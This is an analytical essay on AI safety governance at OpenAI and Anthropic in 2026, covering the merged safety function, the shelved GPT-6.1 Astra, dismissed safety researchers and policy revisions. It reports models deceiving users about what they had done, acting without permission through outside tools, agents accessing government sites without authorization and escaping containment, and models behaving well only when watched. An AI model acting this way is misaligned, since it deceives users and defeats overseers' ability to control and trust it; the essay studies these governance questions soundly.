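Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate kinds of risk. They disagree about whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team, but it matters more whether anyone has the job of combining the separate assessments. For example, a model might have only moderate knowledge of biology but be able to hack into a laboratory's ordering system. A biology specialist and a security specialist who each looked only at their own subject could both approve it. Constantin concluded that no single team had an overall view of the risks any longer. Jain could presumably consider all the subjects together, but one executive has less time for this than a team would.

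OpenAI was changing its rules as well as its teams. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cybersecurity. The new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. A company that accepts this much overhead is not neglecting safety altogether. But when a company reassigns its assessors and rewrites its standard within a few weeks, outsiders have trouble telling whether a later decision was strict.

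### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

If merging safety with research weakens safety, OpenAI should have become more willing to release doubtful models. In one prominent case, less than three months after the merger, OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model OpenAI dropped was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Jain said it was also more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Researchers raised these concerns during internal testing, and Zeff described the decision as a rare case of a major developer dropping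 a release over safety.

This release was stopped because the model behaved unreliably. OpenAI had made a different kind of decision a few weeks earlier about the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, rated Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded to this dangerous ability by strengthening its safeguards, and it released Astra that month.

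The shelving disproves the strongest version of the prediction, that a safety team under a research executive can't stop anything. It may also be evidence that written rules can stop a release. In 2025, after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to letting behavioral problems, including deception, block a launch, and deception was one of the two reasons it gave for the shelving. A firm rule could have led to the same decision under either reporting line.

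However, OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be cautious that week. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for an industry slowdown, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. OpenAI also had new products to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) noted that the company had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the previous week.

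A decision to shelve a model is weaker evidence of a strong safety function when the company is under public pressure to shelve it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks the merged safety function is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one would shelve a model with these test results 80 percent of the time, and a weak one would do so 10 percent of the time in a quiet month. A decision to shelve the model in a quiet month should then raise the observer's confidence that the function is strong from 50 percent to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 percent. If public pressure makes a weak function shelve the model half the time, the same decision should raise that confidence only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 percent.

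One decision also can't show how often the company overrules its safety staff. If they objected to ten models and the company released nine anyway, the one it held back would be weaker evidence that they can stop a release. The best evidence would be a complete list of objections, showing who raised each one, who decided and what happened next. Internal auditors could keep this list and give it to the board.

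The public also cannot easily tell whether anyone used a veto. Jain explained the decision, but a decision tests a veto's strength only when a more powerful executive wants to release the model. If Altman and Glaese agreed with Jain, this one did not. Eleven weeks was also too short for the merger's effects to appear if people relax their standards gradually, as normalization of deviance implies.

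The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion about OpenAI. It blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. They also concern a failure that began before the merger, so even if true, they are not evidence about the effect of merging.

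### Stopping more than a release

The power to block a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI used only internally. An AI model can do harm during training, testing or internal use, long before anyone decides whether to release it. If safety staff can intervene only at launch, they may act months too late.

OpenAI has begun to treat these stages separately. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument about the risks, backed by evidence. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and admitted that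 it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, including isolated environments for research and close monitoring for internal use.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to continue, whereas the *Challenger* engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe. But somebody must be able to reject the safety case. If the research executive who wants the training run also approves its safety case, the requirement may do little more than delay the run while the document is written.

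### Speaking up

Someone who can stop a release still has to find out what is wrong with the model. Often the person who knows is a junior researcher, who can tell a manager, a confidential hotline, the board, internal audit or a government agency. Telling the manager is quickest, and the manager usually understands the problem best but may also have caused it. A board member has more power but needs more explanation. Schuett proposed that internal auditors act as a contact point for whistleblowers, which would let employees bypass senior management without going outside the company.

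In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares, which were often worth far more than their salaries, if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Altman apologized, and OpenAI dropped the practice. The following month, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

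California addressed part of this gap in 2025 with a law known as SB 53. As enacted, it protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report, with reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report. But the law protects disclosures only to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it does not cover disclosures to a journalist or an independent evaluator such as METR.

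Legal protection helps only after an employer retaliates, and people often keep quiet for smaller reasons, such as not wanting to look foolish. The Harvard scholar Amy Edmondson uses the term *psychological safety* for a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Edmondson found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors.

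Edmondson's idea came from her earlier study of drug errors in hospital units, published in 1996. Units with better leadership had higher recorded error rates, probably because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes, while nurses elsewhere hid them. The sample was small. AI developers' incident counts are ambiguous in the same way. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which could mean that its containment was poor, that its staff were good at finding and reporting failures, or both.

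Psychological safety has limits as a model for AI companies because Edmondson mainly studied the risk of embarrassment within a team. A researcher who questions a launch worth billions of dollars may trust their whole team and still fear an executive three levels up.

### The October 2026 dismissals

That fear became a public issue when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1, 2026. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups examining it.

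The researchers gave their own accounts a week later. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said the company had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three wrote that Wang had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. They said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three also denied leaking information about Astra to the press.

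OpenAI denied that it had punished dissent, saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told reporters that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not fire employees for raising concerns.

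The public evidence does not show who is right. Some of OpenAI's secrets could help attackers, and the company may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel investigation, but it has given outsiders no way to check its account. The researchers have described their conduct in detail, though they have an obvious interest in defending it.

The dispute is partly about formalization. OpenAI said that the three had violated "clear policies". Korbak and colleagues replied that nothing like the Hugging Face investigation had happened before, that "internal policies were being developed in real time", and that they had followed the norms of the moment. Burns and Stalker's organic firms work this way. This lets a researcher help an outside investigator without waiting for a lawyer. It also leaves the researcher badly exposed if a manager later decides that the exchange went too far,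 because the researcher has no written permission to show.

Whatever the real reason for the firings, colleagues who believe that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR will be careful about talking to METR. Korbak and colleagues said this chilling effect had already begun, though nobody has published a survey or a count of internal reports that would confirm it.

The researchers asked OpenAI to give outside auditors the access it had promised, ensure that its models can still be monitored, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. Clear rules on sharing would fit Adler and Borys's idea of enabling procedures if they specified what a researcher must remove from a document, what the researcher may send without asking, and whom to ask about the rest. The rules would also need to assign difficult cases to someone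 outside the research and safety hierarchy. Otherwise, a researcher helping to investigate an executive's mistake might need that executive's permission to share the evidence. The same problem could arise with the outside auditors that developers have promised to hire under a White House accord.

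## Safety when technology and rules change fast

The researchers OpenAI dismissed said they were helping with an outside investigation while the company was still writing its rules for such investigations. In a turbulent field, rules will often lag behind the work, and how far depends on how fast the field is changing and how predictable the changes are.

### Measuring turbulence

Some researchers measure turbulence by asking managers how quickly their technology or their customers' tastes are changing, while others use industry figures. In a widely copied method from 1984, Gregory Dess and Donald Beard fitted a straight line to an industry's sales over several years, then divided the standard error of the line's slope by average sales. The standard error is larger when the yearly figures are scattered further from the line.

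On this measure of turbulence, an industry with sales of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 over five years scores zero because its sales lie on a straight line, even though they quintupled. An industry with sales of 20, 40, 10, 50 and 30 has the same average but scores about 0.18. So steady change isn't turbulent on this measure, however fast it is. But safety staff also have to worry about speed. If a team needs six months to build a new set of tests and a new model arrives every four months, the team will be late even if every model arrives on schedule.

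In 1987, the management scholar Frances Milliken distinguished between not knowing how the environment will change, not knowing how the change will affect the organization, and not knowing how to respond. An AI developer may be confident that its next model will be better at hacking and still not know whether the model could break out of a test environment, or which safeguards would hold.

### How turbulent AI development is

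OpenAI releases models frequently. David Robinson, a member of its safety team who resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years there, oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). That is an average of at least one launch every three and a half months. The pace was faster by the time he left, since OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in September and had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October.

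AI capabilities have grown quickly too. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI wrote most of its original Preparedness Framework in December 2023. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that by August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework and considered the original obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. At the seven-month doubling rate, task length would have grown about 24-fold between those dates.

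Much of the workforce is also new. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in just over a year, according to Calvin French-Owen, a departing employee whose account Willison (2025) summarized. By then, French-Owen had been there longer than about 70 percent of his colleagues. In a company growing this fast, few people remember why an old rule exists.

Regulation has changed more slowly, but developers now have legal duties that they didn't have in 2024. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet both sets of requirements (OpenAI, 2026). This framework is tied to legal definitions, such as thresholds for the amount of computing used in training. The company said it would keep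 developing its older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. Having two documents lets OpenAI revise its own methods without changing the one tied to the law, but staff have to know which document governs a decision.

These figures come mostly from one frontier AI company. A startup that adapts someone else's model for dentists perhaps faces the same regulators, but it has much less uncertainty about what its product can do.

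### Reducing, absorbing and creating uncertainty

In *Risk management from an organizational psychology perspective* (2011), the organizational psychologist Gudela Grote argued that managers should consider keeping or even increasing uncertainty, not only trying to remove it as they tend to do. She regards uncertainty as a neutral source of risk, because not knowing what causes what can lead to either losses or opportunities. In later work she described three approaches to uncertainty, each with its own organizational structure.

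*Reducing* uncertainty means planning the work in advance, standardizing it and automating what people might get wrong. Control is central, as in a mechanistic structure. This works when there is little uncertainty to begin with. When there is a lot, the plans fail, and managers can make things worse by responding to each failure with more planning.

*Absorbing* uncertainty means accepting that surprises will happen and preparing people to recover from them. Control is decentralized, and people close to the work need quick feedback and enough authority to act on it.

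*Creating* uncertainty means experimenting to find out something new. People organize themselves, and managers influence them mainly through incentives and limits on what they may try. This approach goes further than Burns and Stalker's organic firm, which mostly responds to outside changes.

An AI developer could use all three against one hazard. To keep a model from helping someone make a poison, the developer could require a fixed set of tests before release, have staff watch for misuse afterwards and let them cut off accounts, and pay outsiders to look for new ways around the safeguards. If the outsiders find one, the developer can add it to the fixed tests.

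Professions also differ in which approach they trust. Grote cites work by John Carroll suggesting that engineers and executives believe in designing uncertainty out of a system, while the people who operate it know how much uncertainty remains. So she recommended that experts, the people affected and the decision makers map the uncertainties together before choosing an approach. At an AI developer, that group should include the people who read the monitoring alerts as well as the researchers who designed the model.

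### Four tasks at one developer

Grote and her colleagues also classified teamwork by how much stability and how much flexibility a task demands. Stability here means predictable, controlled performance.

| Stability | Flexibility | Example | How people coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Debriefing after the work | By talking among themselves, with few rules and little leadership |
| High | Low | Running an industrial process | Through procedures and built-in technical controls |
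| Low | High | Inventing something new | By adjusting to one another and sharing leadership |
| High | High | A complex emergency operation in surgery | Through firm leadership or strong shared norms, while different people take the lead on parts of the task |

Securing model weights requires high stability and little flexibility. Because a developer can't take back stolen weights, it should decide in advance who may copy them, require a second person's approval, and log every access automatically. Nobody moving the weights should need to improvise. The people who test these defenses need more freedom than those who work within them, because attackers improvise.

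A training run that is going to plan can turn into an emergency. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* recounts one such case from Robinson's essay. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, but they failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. An agent that acts once every five seconds could take 1,800 actions in that time. For alarms like this, it would be safer if the monitor stopped the run at once and people then decided whether to restart it.

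*Exploratory research* needs little stability and a lot of flexibility, as long as a failed idea wastes only an afternoon. It needs more stability when an experiment gives a powerful model access to the internet. According to TechSpot, OpenAI paused research that let its frontier models run code or go online. Some of this work later resumed under tighter controls, but much of the work with Astra had to wait for new safeguards, including network isolation, reduced privileges and simulated attacks. The researchers' questions were presumably as open as before, but a more capable model meant that the work needed more stability. A developer can meet both needs by restricting the computers without restricting the questions researchers ask.

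Incident response requires a great deal of both mechanistic and organic structure. The fire department that Bigley and Roberts studied combined the two by giving everyone a clear commander and letting the commander rearrange the team. An AI developer also needs to let the engineer who understands the model lead the effort to contain it, even if the commander outranks them.

The review after an incident should have low demands on both counts, which none of these tasks has. The people involved will probably learn less from it if they have to hold it between two launches, with a lawyer checking every sentence.

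Grote's scheme draws on teams in fields such as surgery and process control. Nobody has tested whether AI developers that follow it have fewer incidents. The scheme assumes that people notice when demands change. In the training run that Robinson described, the alarm worked, but the company was slow to switch from routine to emergency operation.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

A developer that can't foresee a model's faults may decide to find them through *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a system, observing what happens and correcting the problems before releasing the next one. Each release creates uncertainty, which the developer then absorbs by observing and correcting.

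OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, explained why the company had adopted the approach. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work a person can, to arrive in a sudden jump. If so, a developer could only practice for that moment, learning about safety by treating existing systems with much more caution than their apparent power called for. OpenAI had done this in 2019, when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expected a continuous series of better systems, and believed it could best make the next one safe by learning from the current one. It also believed that gradual releases would give society time to adapt.

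Its best evidence came in July 2026, in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Some employees had been using a new model that could work on long tasks. It failed in ways that no pre-deployment test had captured, so OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from these failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions as well as single ones, since a series of permitted steps can add up to something forbidden. OpenAI also found that models that improved on tests based on real incidents behaved more safely in actual use.

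That is an advantage over testing alone, because people can't write a test for a failure nobody has imagined. But this trial was small, its users were OpenAI's own staff, and the company could end it at any time. It is stronger evidence for careful internal trials than for launching to the public.

Critics had objected to OpenAI's reasoning well before then. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the 2025 post tilted the company toward releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. The *Challenger* engineers faced the same burden of proof. MIRI, a research institute that is pessimistic about controlling very advanced AI, asked in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* what OpenAI meant by "continuous" and said that its plan relied on unproven assumptions. The ambiguity matters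 because progress can be continuous and still be too fast to learn from, for example if a slightly better model arrives every week.

### Robinson's resignation

Robinson, who had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, made a different objection in his *Atlantic* essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published on October 3, 2026. He accepted that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error". But fixing problems only after they appear is bound to produce occasional failures, and he argued that the stakes of those failures grow with the technology's capabilities, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported. A chatbot's failure might be an offensive answer, but he asked readers to imagine autonomous agents that never sleep, behaving like a ransomware gang and locking up hospitals' computers.

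The safety staffer who quit OpenAI wanted AI developers to run more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." Wallstreetcn reported that he could not recall meeting a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down. He also wanted researchers to work out how to make models choose safely when nobody is watching before anyone builds much stronger systems.

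The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarized the departing leader's complaint as being about culture rather than a missing rule. But the remedies he proposed are mostly structural and scientific. A company can decide to pay for backups, planning time and experienced hires, so his proposals are more practical than the title of his essay suggests.

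OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. It told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. One example of a model it held back was GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had shelved five days before the essay appeared. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and had put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

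This reply answers the charge that OpenAI never slows down, but it answers Robinson's main argument less well, because a company that slows down after each failure is still learning by trial and error. The shelving is better evidence for OpenAI, since testers caught that model's faults before the public could use it.

### When trial and error is a safe way to learn

Robinson's argument depends on whether the damage from each failure grows faster than the developer learns to avoid failing. Suppose a developer learns enough from each release to cut the chance of a serious failure by a fifth, while the damage such a failure would do doubles. The expected damage, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do, then grows by a factor of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 per release.

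After five more releases, the expected damage is more than ten times what it was at the start, even though the chance of failure has fallen to about 3.3 percent and the developer can truthfully report that it has never been more reliable. To keep the expected damage level, the developer would have to halve the chance of failure with each release. If the damage from a failure grew by only 10 percent per release, the same rate of learning would be enough to reduce the expected damage.

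The industries that Robinson admires learned much of what they know from accidents. Crash investigators have recommended many of aviation's rules, and nuclear operators changed their training and shared more information after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that a society that forbids every trial that might go wrong gives up the safety it would have gained by learning. An AI developer that released nothing would discover some faults later, perhaps in a more powerful model.

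But aviation could learn this way because everyone can see that an aircraft has crashed, the damage is terrible but limited, investigators can usually recover the flight recorder, and their findings apply to thousands of aircraft of the same type. AI failures often lack one or more of these features. Nobody noticed the earliest intrusion by Anthropic's models for about three months, so the company could not learn from it during that time. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o within a day, but nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once a model has given them to a stranger. Lessons from one model may also not apply to the next if it has new capabilities.

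A model might behave well because it detects that people are watching it. According to Wallstreetcn, Robinson doubted that safety tests could reveal a model's real intentions. If he is right, a developer could come to trust a model it should distrust after a long period without incidents.

Trial and error is reasonable when people will notice a failure quickly, can undo most of the harm and have time to apply the lesson. Developers can often meet these conditions for early versions of a model by keeping the trial small and inside the company, for example by having fifty employees use the model on isolated computers while someone reads the logs. They can't meet them for a failure that would be irreversible the first time. OpenAI's term covers both a small internal trial and a launch to hundreds of millions of people, which makes the dispute harder to settle.

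### Anthropic's 2026 policy revision

To prevent irreversible failures, a developer needs to decide in advance when it will stop. Anthropic did this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, inspired by the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its existing safeguards, and not to resume until the safeguards were adequate.

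Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, removed that promise in its general form. Anthropic now separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and some of the most demanding safeguards were on the industry's list. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it was leading the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. It also newly committed to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grades of its own progress, and to issue a public report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

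Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not acted as it had hoped when it wrote the original policy. No company could achieve the strongest security measures alone. If careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company alone to bind itself while competitors raced ahead.

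Critics thought Anthropic had dropped the promise just as keeping it was becoming expensive. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, was more sympathetic and welcomed the emphasis on openness. But he warned that without sharp thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's complaint about unclear tests is fair, since people cannot settle an argument with a threshold that nobody can locate. But Anthropic had already handled that problem once under the old policy. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards of the third safety level, so it applied them as a precaution. Unclear tests could have been a reason to stop sooner. Competition explains the change in policy better, and Anthropic was open about that.

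OpenAI had allowed for competition more directly in its April 2025 framework, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). This clause applies only after a rival has released such a system, whereas Anthropic gave up its general promise because of what rivals might do during a pause.

Barkett and colleagues' proposal to code each revision as stricter or looser would not work well here, because the new policy is looser about stopping and stricter about reporting. A single score would also leave out Anthropic's reasons, which include both new information about safety tests and the behavior of its competitors.

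The reporting duties that Anthropic added take about the same amount of work whatever its competitors do. Stopping development puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when rivals are close behind, which is probably also when it is most tempted to cut corners. A promise to stop is therefore more likely to last if rivals have to stop too. OpenAI has said it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Under California's law, which does not go that far, a large developer may loosen its own framework but must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days.

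## Startups and the laboratories that grew out of them

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both rewrote safety rules in 2026, each began with a handful of founders who could settle most questions by talking. In *Revisiting Burns and Stalker*, Sine, Mitsuhashi and Kirsch (2006) studied new internet ventures from 1996 to 2001 and found evidence against the advice, drawn from Burns and Stalker, that such a company should keep its structure loose for as long as its technology keeps changing.

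Internet ventures did better when their founding teams had more formal and more specialized roles, even though the internet was then a young and turbulent industry, where organic firms should have had the advantage. The ventures also did better with higher *administrative intensity*, which is roughly the share of people who run the organization instead of making its product. University of Maryland's *Faculty Research Profile David Kirsch* describes a panel of early internet service providers, which seems to be the same sample. It quotes Kirsch as saying that most entrepreneurs spend very little time organizing internally, and that more structure is "correlated with better performance over time".

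The correlation may have other explanations. Founders who manage well may also be more likely to write job descriptions, or success may have come first and paid for the structure, as with Lawrence and Lorsch's firms.

### The liability of newness

Sine and colleagues based their prediction on the *liability of newness*, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 term for the tendency of new organizations to fail more often than old ones. People in a new organization have to learn their jobs without predecessors to ask. They work out who does what as they go, which takes time and causes quarrels. Many of them are strangers with little reason yet to trust one another, and the organization has no settled relationships with customers or suppliers. Formal roles spare the founders some of these difficulties.

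Burns and Stalker could still be right about the firms they studied. Their Scottish companies had accumulated job descriptions for years and needed fewer, while an internet venture in 1997 might have had none. If a moderate amount of structure is best, adding a rule will help a firm like the internet venture and hurt one like the Scottish companies, even if both are in the same industry.

Sine and colleagues studied business performance, so their result is not evidence that formal startups are safer. But Stinchcombe's reasoning also applies to safety. Suppose a startup of twelve people offers a chatbot, and some users complain that it encouraged them to stop taking their medication. If reading complaints is nobody's job, each of the twelve may assume that someone else does it. The founders would notice within weeks if nobody were selling the product, but they might not learn for a year that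 nobody was reading the complaints. A startup may therefore need to assign its safety roles earlier than its commercial ones.

### A randomized test in Peru

*The Family that Builds the Iron Cage Together, Stays Together* (Foley, Coles and Sine, 2024) uses a randomized trial, whereas most research on this question compares firms that chose their own structures. The sample was 1,401 young businesses in the Lima area, such as restaurants, tour companies and exporters. A nonprofit gave 777 of them 14 to 18 training sessions over six or seven months, and the other 624 got no training. Trainers helped the owners write down job descriptions, organization charts, routines and financial records, and settle who could make which decisions.

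A little over a year after it ended, the training had raised monthly revenue by 82 percent among firms that kept their money separate from that of the owner's family, but had cut revenue by 34 percent among firms that shared a bank account with the family.

Foley and colleagues explain the difference by *particularism*, the bending of rules to suit personal relationships. Among strangers, people may bend rules for their own benefit, but relatives who share the family's money have reasons to bend them for the good of the business, and they know one another's abilities. In one family's bicycle shop, a brother used to fetch supplies, work the register and make deliveries as needed. After the training, he was responsible only for supplies and had to talk to his brothers before helping with anything else.

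The size of these effects may not be typical. The bank that supplied the sample had picked clients it thought likely to default on their loans soon, and Foley and colleagues had no revenue figures from before the training for the control group. The training also covered bookkeeping, which might have raised revenue without any change in roles. When the researchers tested whether formal roles accounted for the gain in the separated firms, the result was only marginally significant.

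The typical AI startup takes money from investors and hires strangers, so it resembles the firms that gained in the trial. The trial measured shared money rather than kinship. Anthropic's founders include a brother and sister, but the company would count as separated because outsiders fund it.

Particularism is a safety concern when a founder lets a trusted engineer skip a test. The engineer may deserve the trust, but that is not evidence that the model is safe. Newer colleagues will also find it hardest to refuse an early employee who has been right many times.

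### Flat startups

A startup can have written roles without having many managers, so its hierarchy has to be assessed separately. *The myth of the flat start-up* (Lee, 2022) examined a large sample of video game developers. Those with fewer levels of management tended to do better creatively but worse commercially. Lee's explanation is that a few managers had to direct everyone and couldn't keep up, while their subordinates drifted into power struggles and aimless exploration.

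Influence was also unequal in startups without managers. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Startups Need Hierarchical Structure*, Lee said that male employees, who are usually the majority, tend to gain influence when nobody is in charge and secure the most promising projects. A safety researcher at a flat AI startup may likewise be free to object to any decision but lack the influence to change it.

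Safety work needs some of both things that Lee measured. Finding a fault that nobody has imagined is creative work, and may go better when no manager assigns the ideas. Running the same tests on every model, including one that is behind schedule, depends on execution. A small company could let its testers explore freely for most of the month and still name one person who must confirm that the required tests are complete.

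### What small AI firms did about responsibility

Research on responsible practice at small AI firms is mostly several years old, and it concerns privacy, fairness and transparency more than catastrophe. Vakkuri and colleagues studied AI projects in startup-like settings in 2020. The title of their paper, "This is just a prototype", comes from an excuse for putting off ethical questions. The excuse is reasonable until customers start using the prototype, but a firm without a written definition of a release may not notice when that happens.

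Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people about machine learning outside the largest technology companies, including at startups. These organizations faced many of the same difficulties as their bigger competitors, but they had less money, no research team to consult and a greater risk of going out of business. A startup with only four months of funding left can't easily spend a month on testing.

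Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI startups for a 2022 paper and found that 58 percent had adopted a set of AI principles. Startups were more likely to have principles if they shared data with large technology firms, had felt the effects of privacy regulation or had raised money from institutional investors after their first round. A startup can adopt principles without acting on them, so it is more informative to look at which startups gave something up to follow them. Startups that shared data with large technology firms and had dealt with Europe's data protection law were more likely to have dropped training data or turned down business.

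That pattern fits institutional theory and is fairly encouraging for safety, since a customer or investor can ask a startup for test results long before a regulator takes an interest. But founders who already cared about ethics may also have sought out demanding partners, and a survey can't easily separate the two explanations.

AI startups' work has changed since the 2020–2022 studies. Many startups now build on a large developer's model and never choose any training data. They depend on the developer's tests, and the developer may update the model without asking them. A company that offers a tutoring app for children needs someone to notice the update and check that the app still refuses the requests it refused before. A startup that trains its own frontier model has a much larger task, for which those studies offer little guidance.

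### OpenAI at three thousand people

Some companies kept the habits of startups after they grew large. French-Owen's July 2025 account described how OpenAI tripled its staff in about a year. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* reports that when he arrived and asked about the roadmap for the next quarter, he was told it didn't exist. A few people would start a project without asking permission, and others joined them if it looked promising. Three or four prototypes of Codex, a coding assistant, were circulating before the company decided to launch one, and the team then released the product in seven weeks. French-Owen compared the early OpenAI to Los Alamos, a group of scientists and tinkerers. Willison quotes him as saying that no style guide applied across the company's code.

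These strongly organic features gave OpenAI's employees the freedom to act, but the company restricted what they knew about one another's work. Nearly all communication ran through Slack, a workplace chat system, which the company had divided into separate spaces with layers of permission. French-Owen regularly read about OpenAI's unannounced products in the press. In Burns and Stalker's organic firms, by contrast, people could take the lead on a problem because they could find out about it.

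This combination makes safety staff's work harder. They can't test a prototype they have never heard of, and when three teams are building similar things, any list of what needs testing is soon out of date. OpenAI had mechanistic controls on the largest decisions, such as its Preparedness Framework and the review before each launch, but these applied late in the process, after the team had spent seven weeks working until midnight.

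French-Owen thought his colleagues cared about doing the right thing. He saw more work on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, than on theoretical ones, such as models that seek power. The attack on Hugging Face a year later doesn't fit neatly into either group, though a model that gets past its containment is arguably closer to the theoretical risks. That suggests a gap in OpenAI's preparations, but French-Owen's account is one engineer's impression from a year spent largely on a product.

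### Anthropic's safety officer and trust

Anthropic has assigned more of its safety work to named positions. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving certain training and deployment decisions, overseeing the resources for the policy, and telling the board about serious noncompliance. Staff could report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously. Anthropic also promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a way to report the officer's own conduct to the board.

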